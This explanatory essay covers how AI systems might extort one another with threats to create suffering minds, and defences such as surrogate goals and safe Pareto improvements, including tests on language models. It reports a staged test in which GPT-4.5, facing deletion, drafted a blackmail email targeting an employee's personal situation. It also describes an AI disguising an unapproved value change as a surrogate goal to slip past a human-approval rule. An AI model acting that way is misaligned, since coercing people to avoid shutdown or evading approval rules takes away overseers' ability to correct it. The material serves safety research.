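DiGiovanni and Kokotajlo also agree that commitments to hurt anyone who refuses would probably be rare. DiGiovanni thinks an agent would take that risk only if it had little to lose and values that are extreme by human standards. Kokotajlo is optimistic about AI systems partly because other agents might join forces against a known bully before it can act. But he is far from confident that such pressure is enough to remove the danger, and has kept the problem among his top priorities. An alliance can deter a threatener only if it can reach it and take away something it values, which is hardest with the kind of agent DiGiovanni describes.

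## Could an AI system change its own values so that extortion fails?

An agent with a refusal policy may still wish it could give in when threatened. It could instead change its values so that the threat no longer makes it want to give in. Drawing on Schelling's work, Parfit (1984) described a man who does this during a robbery.

An armed robber orders a man to open the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away, and the robber says that in five minutes he will start shooting the man's children one by one. Handing over the gold may not save anyone, because the family could describe the robber's car to the police, which gives him a reason to kill them. If the man ignores the threat, the robber may shoot one child to prove that he means it. But the man has a drug that makes people briefly and extremely irrational, and he swallows some. He reels about the room, saying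 that he loves his children and so wants the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit called this "rational irrationality". Taking the drug is rational, even though it makes the man act irrationally. He might hurt himself or his children before the police arrive, but the risk is small because he has no gun. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) makes the harm more vivid. In this version, the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man gains nothing by acting crazy. He still beats his children because he loves them, and burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them.

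The drug works because the robber can see that the man has changed, and the harm it does is tolerable because the effect soon wears off. An AI system that rewrote its goals would also need others to notice, but it might keep the new goals for much longer and have far more power to act on them.

### Why an AI system might rewrite its goals

Agents normally have a reason to protect their goals. An AI that wants paperclips will judge switching its goal to thumbtacks by how many paperclips would result, and so reject it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that the presence of other agents creates exceptions. (A utility function is a numerical description of everything an agent wants.) They expect an AI to change its goals mainly when it expects the change to serve its old goals, cares how others treat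 it, and has goals that others can at least partly observe.

An AI could publicly give itself a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail, and blackmailers who believed this would probably leave it alone. But a threatener could also change its own values. If it gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, it would want to punish anyone who refused and spare anyone who complied, which would make its threats believable. An AI could win a larger share in ordinary bargaining in the same way, but two AIs that did this might make incompatible demands.

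A threatener could demand a change of values. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each changes its goals to value both objects equally. A powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless both adopt its values. They agree because, under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, after two changes that each looked worthwhile at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that it should have accepted the first change only together with a bar on later changes that would be a loss by its original goals.

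### Three changes compared

Suppose again that A is indifferent to suffering and threatens to create suffering minds unless B, which cares about suffering, gives up a galaxy.

If system A threatens to cause suffering unless system B complies, B could change its values so that it no longer cares about suffering. A would then gain nothing from the threat, but this might be a disaster by B's original values, because B would also stop preventing suffering that had nothing to do with threats. B could limit the damage by becoming indifferent only to suffering that someone creates as a threat. Even then, if A had already committed itself to carrying out the threat, the suffering would happen and B would no longer try to stop it.

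Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* mentions a milder idea from Stuart Armstrong, capping how bad any outcome can count as being. Once a threat reaches the cap, threatening more minds would add no pressure. But B would also be indifferent between a catastrophe at the cap and one a thousand times larger, so it might do nothing to keep the first from becoming the second.

B could instead keep caring about suffering and come to value refusal for its own sake. If conceding is a loss of 30 for B and the threatened suffering is a loss of 100, a new dislike of conceding worth more than 70 would make B refuse. This deters exactly the same threateners as a refusal policy does. But B no longer feels any temptation to abandon the policy, which is a drawback when circumstances change. In his later paper, Parfit adds a rescue party to the story of the bomber who demands a coconut. The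 victim could now hand over the coconut and soon be free, but if he can't lose his disposition to ignore threats, he dies on the day the rescuers arrive.

B would also have to write the distinction between extortion and trade into its goals, and that distinction is hard to draw. Miller and colleagues point out that B would still need to be willing to pay a barista for a latte, or to bribe an enemy to become an ally.

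Finally, B could adopt a surrogate goal, a harmless extra goal for A to threaten instead of B's original one. A might threaten B as often as before, and B might give in as often, but if B refused and A carried out the threat, it would do less damage.

| Change to B's values | Main cost by B's original values | Does it prevent threats? | If A carries out a threat anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop caring about suffering | B stops preventing suffering from any source | Yes, if A knows about the change | The suffering happens |
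| Value refusal for its own sake | B refuses even when conceding would be better | Yes, if A checks before threatening | The suffering happens |
| Adopt a surrogate goal | B still loses what it concedes, and perhaps slightly more | No | Something trivial is lost |

### How a surrogate goal works

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" in 2017. In Baumann's example, Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. She makes herself care intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across. If this works, Bob threatens to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the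 sphere and Alice stays alive.

In the dispute over the galaxy, B could change its values so that it objects to A running a certain meaningless calculation as much as it objects to A running suffering minds on the same computers for the same length of time. If A then threatened to run the calculation instead and B refused to give in, carrying out the threat would waste some computing power but cause no suffering.

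An invented example shows why A might go along with this. Suppose A gains 10 if B gives in and loses 2 by carrying out a threat, and B gives in 80% of the time. A's expected gain from the threat is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2, or 7.6. B loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the suffering happens, so its expected loss is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100, or 28. If B responds to the surrogate threat in the same way, A still expects to gain 7.6 because it is indifferent to suffering, while B's expected loss by its original values falls to 8.

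But A has a reason to switch only if the surrogate threat is worth more to it than the threat of suffering. B knows that the calculation is harmless, so it might be tempted to resist slightly more often. If B gave in only 70% of the time, the surrogate threat would be worth 6.4, and A would go on threatening suffering. B therefore needs to make the surrogate slightly more attractive, for instance by choosing a calculation that lowers A's payoff by 1.5 instead of 2. This raises the value of the threat to 7.7 if B gives in as often as it would to the original threat.

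Baumann argues that the change should otherwise be as neutral as possible toward threateners. If it made extortion less profitable, they might punish B for adopting it, and they would target B's original goal because B still cares about that goal when deciding whether to change. If it made extortion much more profitable, B would face more of it.

A must also believe that B's values have changed, because A chooses what to threaten based on what it thinks B wants. If A thinks the surrogate goal is a trick, it will still threaten suffering. But once B really cares about the surrogate goal, it would rather nobody knew, because knowing about it invites others to threaten it. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it.

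Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* argues that making a surrogate goal credible conflicts with the requirement that it have no effect on behavior unless someone makes a threat. Alice, for example, should not spend her life hunting for platinum spheres. But observers often learn what an agent wants by watching what it does, so A would see plenty of evidence that B cares about suffering and none that it cares about the calculation. B could waste some resources on the surrogate to convince A, but it would be better for developers to build AI systems that have the surrogate from the start and whose goals others can inspect.

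A might also threaten both things at once to increase the pressure. To discourage this, Baumann recommends a surrogate with no upper limit, so that a threatener can raise the stakes by threatening to make a bigger sphere instead.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea. He thought it failed because an agent with a surrogate goal would have reason to protect that goal with a second surrogate, or to delete it. Baumann replies that the agent could make itself value keeping its new goals. An updateless agent might not need new goals, since it could follow a policy of treating surrogate threats as seriously as real ones.

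In a more ambitious version of the idea, the threatener's revenge serves the system's original goal. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximizer that visibly makes itself hate green paperclips, so that its future enemies will produce more paperclips to hurt it. Baumann discusses the same possibility but considers it particularly brittle.

### Why a threatener might keep the original target

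B may not know which threat A would lose less by carrying out. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, studies a threatener that privately knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat, including through damage to its reputation or the reactions of others. In the example above, suppose A would actually lose 5 by running the meaningless calculation, perhaps because its allies would think it weak. The surrogate threat is then worth only 7 to A, so A threatens suffering instead, and B's precaution fails even though B made no mistake.

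B could insure against this by giving in to surrogate threats more often. Here, giving in slightly more than 84% of the time would be enough to make A switch, and B's average loss would be about 8.4, still far below 28. When the original harm is this bad, B should accept a somewhat larger loss for a margin of safety. But B can't tell threateners apart, so it has to give in equally often to all of them. A threatener that would lose only 2 by running the calculation could now expect to gain about 8.1 instead of 7.6, and some agents that would not otherwise have threatened B will now do so.

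How hard one threat is to carry out relative to the other can also change after B has chosen its surrogate. Better mining could make platinum spheres easy to produce, or industry could use up the platinum. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate threat that becomes harder or easier to carry out along with the original. A calculation that runs on the same computers as suffering minds would meet this condition fairly well, unless other agents treat the two threats differently.

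Other agents may affect whether an extortionist targets the surrogate goal or the original one. Death threats are illegal, but the police may take less interest in a man who threatens to make a platinum sphere. This makes the surrogate a more attractive target, but it may also lead to more extortion. Other agents can also make the original target more attractive. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, Bob can put pressure on the whole family with a single death threat, whereas threatening to make a sphere would frighten only Alice.

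This could be a serious problem for threats of suffering, because many agents might care about suffering. If ten of them adopted ten different surrogates, A would need to threaten ten meaningless calculations to put pressure on them all, whereas threatening to create one population of suffering minds would be enough. The agents could agree on a shared surrogate, but Baumann points out that each might have a reason to choose a different one, for example because an unusual surrogate might attract fewer threats. Baumann knows of no clear solution.

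B's surrogate goal would also fail to redirect some threateners. One that enjoyed causing suffering would lose something by threatening the surrogate goal instead, and one that bound itself to a threat before learning about the surrogate goal would carry out the original threat.

### The general result

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) developed the idea into a theory of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to bargaining that leave no party worse off. In its opening example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a commission of expert strategists, who can demand the desert or give way. The payoffs below list the first country's payoff first.

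| | Second country demands | Second country gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **First country demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **First country gives way** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, their armies fight a devastating war. Either country could decide not to raise an army, but its rival would then invade, so by default both raise one.

The two countries can do better without predicting what the commissions will choose. They jointly instruct the commissions to raise no army and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. When both demand the desert, however, there is no war, and each country actually gets 1 instead of −3. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. Without the new instructions, this would lead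 to war one time in sixteen. With them, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If the commissions play some other way, neither country ends up worse off.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement on the default ones exactly when each outcome of the old game can be matched with an outcome of the new game that is at least as good for everyone. They also prove that parties whose programs can read each other's code can adopt any such improvement in equilibrium if the default gives each party at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent.

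The method for finding improvements relies on two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another of their options no matter what the other representatives do, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is easier to doubt. Schelling showed that the names and context of options can affect which ones people choose, and a commission that knows no soldiers will die may make bolder demands. The argument works only if the representatives really treat the harmless clash as being as bad as war.

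In some games, one party can create a safe Pareto improvement by changing only its own representative's instructions. Surrogate goals work this way when only the target of extortion changes its representative's instructions.

Oesterheld has since pointed out a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2026 research agenda discusses. Such an improvement is better than a particular default, but an agent that can adopt one may have other options. For example, B might be able to commit to refusing every threat, and a proof that a surrogate goal is better than doing nothing doesn't show that it is better than refusing.

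### How often is there an improvement to find?

The two countries could each go without an army, an option neither would normally use. Most earlier methods depended on such options, and many games have none. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), players first play a symbolic copy of the game that has no stakes of its own. They commit in advance to the real actions that will follow each symbolic result, and can also agree to pay each other or to destroy some of their own resources. In simulations with 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, payments and resource destruction both made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common than earlier methods did, and payments helped most.

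A safe Pareto improvement guarantees that nobody does worse, but the improvement can be small and the worst outcome can remain intolerable. In one version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 in a crash. The best arrangement with payments reduces the first driver's loss to 6 but leaves the second driver's at 9.

Their third method achieves more by involving an outsider. In a symmetric version of Chicken, the two drivers' payoffs add up to −18 if they crash and to 6 otherwise. The drivers agree never to crash in reality. If their symbolic moves amount to a crash, they swerve or take turns to secure the total of 6, then pay 24 to the outsider. Each driver is left with −9, exactly as if they had crashed, so neither has a reason to play differently. The outsider gains the 24 points that a crash would have destroyed, and will pay the drivers beforehand for the chance of receiving them. If each driver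 goes straight one time in six, that chance is worth two thirds of a point, which the drivers can share.

This works only for losses that a payment can match. If a target regards astronomical suffering as far worse than losing everything it owns, no payment it could make would be as bad for it as the suffering. A surrogate goal avoids this problem because the target changes how much it cares about something trivial.

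Two sides may still insist on different improvements. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments tended to make this disagreement harder to resolve, because every payment to one side comes from the other.

The parties must also be able to trust each other's commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterward. Verifying a commitment afterward may be easier than proving in advance what an AI system will do.

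### Would softer conflict encourage bigger demands?

The earlier worry that an agent with less to lose will demand more also applies to surrogate goals. If a failed negotiation would lead only to a meaningless calculation, B's designers might tell it to claim more galaxies.

"Participation independence" is the research agenda's term for the promise not to raise a demand when a rival takes part. The agenda also describes "foreknowledge independence", a promise to demand no more than the agent would have if it had known all along that the other side would decline. An AI that demands 60% of a resource whether or not its rival takes part keeps the first promise. But it breaks the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known all along that the rival would decline.

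Researchers disagree about whether the second promise is necessary. If it is, timing matters. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal before deciding what to demand cares about the result, because it already dislikes the surrogate harm as much as the real one. If its designers fix the demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, they are choosing how much risk to take with something they don't care about.

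The lower stakes may also change how threateners behave. A neutral surrogate makes threats no easier or harder for A, so A has no direct reason to make more of them. But bystanders who would have joined forces against an agent that threatened mass suffering might not bother to stop one that threatened a pointless calculation. B could then lose more resources to extortion, although the suffering would be gone.

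### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumors about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with a working surrogate goal should give in to both threats equally often. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat that no model should care about.

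The simplest method was to explain surrogate goals in the prompt and ask the model to adopt one. Another was to fine-tune the model on examples of the desired responses. In the third, the model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the threat as an ordinary one and responded to the rewritten version in a fresh context. Nothing in that context showed that the original threat was harmless, so the model had no reason to take it less seriously.

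Fine-tuning matched the responses best, with the three-step method close behind and the simple prompt far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, it changed the models' choices by about 1% to 5% on average. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%, and the simple prompt by more than 10% when the model answered without reasoning first.

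At first, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers had to change their prompts to tell the models not to give in to pointless threats, because otherwise the experiment could not have distinguished a surrogate goal from a general readiness to obey. A real threatener would have the same difficulty interpreting a model's behavior.

The models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old, so current systems would probably follow the instructions better. More importantly, the experiment tested only targets. No threatener had to decide whether it believed in the surrogate goal or preferred the original target, and those decisions determine whether the method prevents real harm. The scenarios were also simple: every surrogate threat had an obvious real counterpart, and the model could only give in or refuse.

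Safety rules could also stop an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal when it needed one. The research agenda gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, to keep it aligned. If a war between AI systems then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult a human. Developers would have to write this exception narrowly, because an AI that wanted to change its values for other reasons could try to pass the change off as a surrogate goal.

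## Is suffering a useful thing to threaten?

A surrogate goal is worth having only if a threatener would otherwise threaten suffering, and skeptics doubt that many would. An army can take a city by force, or it can hurt the people inside until they surrender. Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that force also works on weeds and floods, but only a victim that can feel pain or has something to lose can be hurt. "To inflict suffering gains nothing and saves nothing directly," he wrote. Apart from sport or revenge, the only purpose of inflicting it is to change what somebody does.

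### Who would care?

A threat to create suffering minds puts no pressure on a system that doesn't care about them, and most systems may not. DiGiovanni, who takes the conflict pathway seriously, agrees that most goals an agent could have give no weight to suffering. According to *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that kills everyone, and far fewer would lead to fates worse than death. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that making an AI care about humans even slightly, and keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

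If that is right, a failure of alignment would leave few systems vulnerable to this kind of threat. A paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer could threaten to destroy each other's paperclips and thumbtacks, and carry out those threats, without creating any suffering minds.

But the goals that are most common among all possible goals may not be the ones AI systems are most likely to have. Developers train systems on human writing and reward behavior that people approve of, which makes some concern for suffering more likely than if goals were picked at random. It is an assumption that this concern would survive in a superintelligence, and *But why would the AI kill us?* gives a reason to doubt it. The evidence is better for humans, many of whom clearly care about suffering. If some of them still direct powerful AI systems, a threatener can pressure them by threatening to cause suffering.

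A threatener also needs only one target. The world would be fairly safe from threats of suffering if every powerful system cared about suffering, or if none did. But suppose there are ten powerful systems, each with an independent 10% chance of caring. The chance of a mixture is then about 65%, compared with 18% if there were only two systems. These numbers are invented, and systems built in similar ways would probably have similar values, which would make a mixture less likely.

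According to Arbital's article, part of the danger comes from successful alignment. An AI that fully shared human values would rank one outcome as the worst possible, and threatening that outcome would be the most effective way to coerce it. The article suggests that early AI systems should do limited tasks and never hold a complete account of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. If a system treated extinction and endless torment as equally bad, threatening torment would achieve no more than threatening extinction. One commenter objected that such a system wouldn't care which of the two happened if it ever had to choose. The people overseeing it would still care, so a threatener could target them instead.

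### How much harm does a threat buy?

The leverage of a threat is the harm it would do to the target, by the target's own values, divided by what the threatener would lose by carrying it out. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* calls this the "threat ratio" and gives an example in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice can press a button that would wipe out all of Bob's money but cost her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Her leverage is 20. If pressing the button would cost her all her money, her leverage would be only 1, and Bob would have good reason to think she was bluffing.

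Leverage limits how profitable a threat can be. Bob won't pay more to avoid the harm than it would cost him, so Alice can't gain more than $20 for every dollar she puts at risk. With a leverage of 1, she can't gain more than she stands to lose.

Suppose system A can spend one unit of resources either on destroying some of system B's resources or on creating whatever B most disvalues. In this invented example, B loses one unit if A chooses destruction. Creating suffering harms B as much as losing 100 units if B cares about suffering, and doesn't harm B otherwise. A demands a concession worth half the harm it threatens.

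| What A threatens | Harm if B cares about suffering | Harm if B is indifferent | A's demand | Success rate A needs to profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | More than 67% |
| Suffering | 100 | 0 | 50 | More than 2%, but an indifferent B never pays |

Threatening destruction works on more targets, but here it would gain A only 0.5 per threat, even if every target gave in. A could do better by threatening suffering if just 3% of targets cared about it and gave in, provided that they owned enough to meet the demand. If A could tell in advance which targets cared, it would threaten only those. So if most agents are indifferent to suffering, as the skeptic argues, A has fewer targets, but threatening suffering can still be useful.

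The example depends heavily on the figure of 100, and nobody has measured the real one. Moorhouse and MacAskill think causing harm gives more leverage than withholding or destroying something good, but *Convergence and Compromise* presents this as a general impression, without data. They would be right if the target gave suffering much more weight than lost happiness, or if extreme suffering took far fewer resources to create than any good that could make up for it. Some humans do weigh suffering that way, but the claim about resources is a guess about technology that doesn't exist.

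Destruction can also have high leverage, and the evidence for this is stronger. In the preface to *Arms and Influence*, quoted in Isegoria's *The power to hurt is a kind of bargaining power* (2026), Schelling observes that any delinquent with a box of matches can burn down in an hour a house that took several man-years to build. If a superintelligence could wreck a rival's factories and computers as easily, destruction might also have a leverage of 100. It would also work on almost any target, so suffering would have no clear advantage.

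A threat to create suffering might still be easier to carry out than a threat to destroy resources. To destroy B's resources, A has to reach them and get past B's defenses. But A could create suffering minds on computers deep inside its own territory, and B would care about them wherever they were. Schelling noted that opposing strengths can cancel each other out, while one side's pain does little to reduce the other's. During the Cold War, nobody doubted that the Soviet Union could kill people in Chicago, even though nobody believed it could seize the city.

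A threat can fail even when the threatener has great leverage. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* presents a model in which greater military power encourages states to make riskier demands, so their threats fail more often. A system that found an unusually painful way to hurt its target could likewise make riskier demands and fail more often.

### Threats aimed at people who care

People sometimes threaten to harm something because others care about it more than they do. In 2005, a website called SaveToby.com announced that its owner would kill and eat a pet rabbit named Toby unless the public sent $50,000. The threat gave people who were happy to eat rabbit no reason to pay. The House Rabbit Society thinks it was most likely a hoax but says people evidently sent thousands of dollars. The fact-checking site Snopes is more doubtful about the money. It reports that SaveToby.com's running total,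 which stood at $16,380.18 on March 1, 2005, was periodically increased to make it look as though people were donating. The case inspired imitators and shows that people think of making such threats, but it is poor evidence that such threats work.

A larger case involved HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product. Under a United Nations scheme, factories in China and elsewhere earned carbon credits for destroying it. After the European Union moved to ban the credits, China threatened to release huge amounts of the gas unless other countries paid, according to *China's greenhouse gas vent threat in bid to extort billions*, a 2011 statement by the environmental campaign group EIA. EIA's *Massive climate subsidies for HFCs industry to continue* puts the cost of destroying the gas at about €0.17 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the credits had sold for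 €10 to €12 on average.

Releasing the gas would have cost the factories nothing directly and saved them the expense of destroying it. It would also have left everyone who worried about the climate worse off, so the leverage was enormous. But some Chinese factories outside the scheme were already releasing theirs. If the others would have done so anyway without payment, China was arguably demanding a high price for a service, which is not strictly extortion.

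AI systems have also looked for what a particular person fears. The legal publication Lawfare describes a staged test in which GPT-4.5 faced deletion and drafted a blackmail email to an employee named Kyle Johnson. In its private reasoning, the model identified his "sensitive personal situation" as the best source of pressure. Sending an email takes almost no effort, so this threat also had high leverage. The test suggests that a capable threatener will choose a threat to fit its target. This supports both sides, because such a threatener would threaten suffering if its target cared most about suffering, but would threaten most other targets with something else.

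### Taking or trading instead

A skeptic can object that A has better uses for its resources than either kind of harm. If A seizes some of B's territory, B loses something that almost any agent wants, and A becomes stronger. Creating suffering minds gains A nothing except perhaps a reputation for carrying out its threats.

Seizing something works better than threatening when A is much stronger than B and wants something it can take without B's help. But Schelling argues that force achieves only what requires no cooperation. By force alone, A couldn't make B reveal a secret, withdraw from an alliance or design a successor that served A's goals.

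Even conquerors have found hostages useful. According to an account that Schelling cites, Genghis Khan at first exterminated his defeated enemies because he thought they could never become friends. He later forced captives, including women, children and old men, to march in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would harm them first. This is evidence that a power able to take things by force may still hurt people to get its way, although a superintelligence with its own machines might not need the cooperation that a human army did.

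Trade is more attractive than extortion because the other side welcomes it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that agents prepare to make future trade easier and to defeat extortion. They may guard against extortion by building up the means to retaliate, forming alliances, or putting their wealth into things nobody can take, such as knowledge. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to help trade by making contracts iron-clad and negotiation very easy. They imagine one group turning the Milky Way into a utopia by ordinary human standards while another, which wants as much happiness as possible, settles all the other galaxies, so that both get nearly everything they want.

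But the same authors think the gains from trade would probably be small between agents that want as many resources as they can get and value the last galaxy as much as the first. Every galaxy that one agent gains is one that the other loses. Many discussions of superintelligence assume goals of this type. If that assumption is correct, threats would be most tempting among the agents that have the least to lose by giving up trade.

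### Retaliation and law

Retaliation reduces a threatener's leverage. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets his own button, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and cost him $1,000. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat would cost her $2,500 instead of $500, and her leverage would fall from 20 to 4.4. Her demand for $1,000 would then be profitable only if it worked more than 71% of the time, up from a third of the time without retaliation.

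Other agents can retaliate on the target's behalf. Modern societies do this by making extortion a crime, which works reasonably well according to *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, given how much most people dislike risk. Private companies can help too, as PayPal did when it eventually shut down the account that collected donations for Toby. These examples are the best evidence that third parties can deter threats, but they come from a world where the police are far stronger than almost any extortionist. No authority had that kind of power over China and the European Union in the dispute over HFC-23.

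If two or three systems controlled nearly everything, there might be no third party strong enough to punish one that made threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill list concentration of power as an obstacle to a good future mainly because fewer moral views would be represented among the powerful, but concentration would also weaken this deterrent. Nobody knows whether power will become that concentrated. If it stays widely spread, a coalition against extortionists is more feasible, although each member would still be tempted to leave the burden of punishing them to the others.

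The argument from third parties is also hard to combine with the argument from indifference. If few powerful agents care about suffering, A has few targets, but those targets have few natural allies. If many care, A would make many enemies by carrying out its threat, but it would also have more agents to extort. The skeptic can avoid this conflict by supposing that agents will punish all extortion, whatever the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* offers a motive for this: an agent that might one day be a target benefits from a general norm against extortion. An agent loses this motive once it is confident that it will only ever be the one making threats.

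Moorhouse and MacAskill are not convinced that a legal ban, agreed in advance, would be acceptable to all sides and remain stable. The gaps they see in existing laws on blackmail and duress, noted earlier, suggest that it is hard to define completely what a ban should cover. Those gaps are weaker evidence that a ban would fail, because a law can leave borderline cases unclear and still prohibit the worst ones, as laws against kidnapping for ransom do.

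Powerful systems could also agree to ban the creation of suffering minds for any purpose, so they wouldn't have to define extortion. A would then break the agreement whether it created such minds to threaten B or to run its factories. A might refuse to sign if workers that didn't suffer were more expensive, and the others could enforce the ban only if they could tell what was running on A's computers.

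## Can a threat to create suffering minds be verified, or would a bluff do?

The target of a threat can't easily tell what is running on the threatener's computers either. When an army burns a city, people can see the smoke from miles away. But if system A threatens to create a trillion suffering minds deep inside its own territory, they would be too far away for system B's defenses to reach or for B to observe directly.

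To take the threat at face value, B would have to believe that A can carry it out, that A has bound itself to do so if B refuses, that A would actually run the computations, and that the computations would feel something.

B could judge from far away whether A had the means to carry out its threat. Large computers use a lot of energy and give off heat, so B might estimate how much A could compute, though not what it was computing. A would find it harder to show that it had committed itself to carrying out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is especially difficult if A could act only long after the conflict was over, since A couldn't prove its resolve by carrying out part of the threat now. The largest threats may be of this kind, because A might need millions of years to settle the galaxies where the minds would run. To find out whether A would run the computations,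 B would have to inspect A's machines and make sure that A wasn't hiding others.

Even a complete copy of A's program might not tell B whether running it would hurt anyone.

### Would the minds feel anything?

A computer simulation of a hurricane doesn't make anything wet, and the philosopher John Searle argued that a simulated brain likewise wouldn't be conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán et al., 2026) replies that a simulated calculator really does add. A hurricane consists of water and moving air, which the simulation leaves out, whereas addition depends only on the steps of the calculation, which the simulation keeps. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a mind is more like the hurricane or the calculator. A's simulated victims could suffer if the right algorithm is enough for consciousness, but if consciousness requires living tissue, A would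 only be producing a very detailed description of suffering.

Chandaria and colleagues also built a model that combines evidence about an AI system with a user's confidence in different kinds of theory. For current language models, it gives a probability of consciousness from below 1% to about 80%, depending on the assumptions. They warn that this range shows how much the assumptions matter and is not established. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 13 perspectives on consciousness and found that the evidence was against the language models of 2024 being conscious, but not decisively. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, but they don't rule out artificial consciousness. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, doubts both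 that AI is obviously not conscious and that it probably already is.

All of this is about systems that companies built to be useful, but A could choose whatever kind of mind B found most convincing, perhaps a detailed brain simulation. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, and the experts considered brain simulations the computer systems most likely to be capable of experience. Their median estimate of the probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90%, though Caviola and Saad caution that the sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important.

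The threat requires minds that can suffer, and consciousness alone doesn't guarantee that. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, distinguishes consciousness from sentience, which includes good and bad feelings. He thinks that if people created a conscious AI by accident, it probably couldn't suffer, but A would be trying to create suffering. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) suggests that researchers could make progress by asking about valence, or whether a state is good or bad for the system, instead of consciousness. But A would have designed the states to be bad, so B would mainly doubt whether the system was conscious at all.

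The minds' behavior would be poor evidence that they suffer. Babic and Wilson (2026) explain in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* that we infer that other people feel pain partly because they behave as we do, presumably for the same reason. The inference fails if a hidden puppeteer produces the behavior, and it is weak for AI systems that developers designed to imitate human speech. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* quotes the philosopher Jonathan Birch as saying there is no comprehensive test for sentience in AI. A's minds would be even harder to judge than a chatbot, because A would want them to seem miserable whether or not they felt anything.

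A superintelligence might find a test for whether software can suffer. McClelland thinks a workable test is at best an intellectual revolution away, and Babic and Wilson limit their pessimism to today's kinds of AI and their near descendants. Until such a test exists, the systems could be wrong in either direction. B might ignore a sincere threat because it wrongly believes that software can't suffer, and A would then cause real suffering. Or both systems might wrongly believe that software can suffer, in which case A could carry out its threat without hurting anyone.

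### Ignoring what nobody can check

Skeptics can argue that B would ignore a threat it couldn't check. A president told that a trillion simulated beings would suffer unless he gave up a province would probably dismiss the threat. If most targets reacted this way, A would have little reason to make the threat.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) shows both the appeal of this response and a difficulty with it. A mugger threatens to shoot the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who points out that the mugger has no gun. Pascal thinks there is perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would keep a promise, so the mugger instead promises to pay back 2,000 times what is in Pascal's wallet. Pascal, who has 10 livres, still refuses. He finds a promise of 20,000 livres much harder to believe than a promise of 100, partly because he doubts the mugger has that much money.

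The mugger now claims to have magic powers and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and would use them to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life for the wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days against a loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Arguably, his mistake was naming a single probability for every possible promise. When the mugger offered 20,000 livres earlier, Pascal had let his confidence fall as the promise grew.

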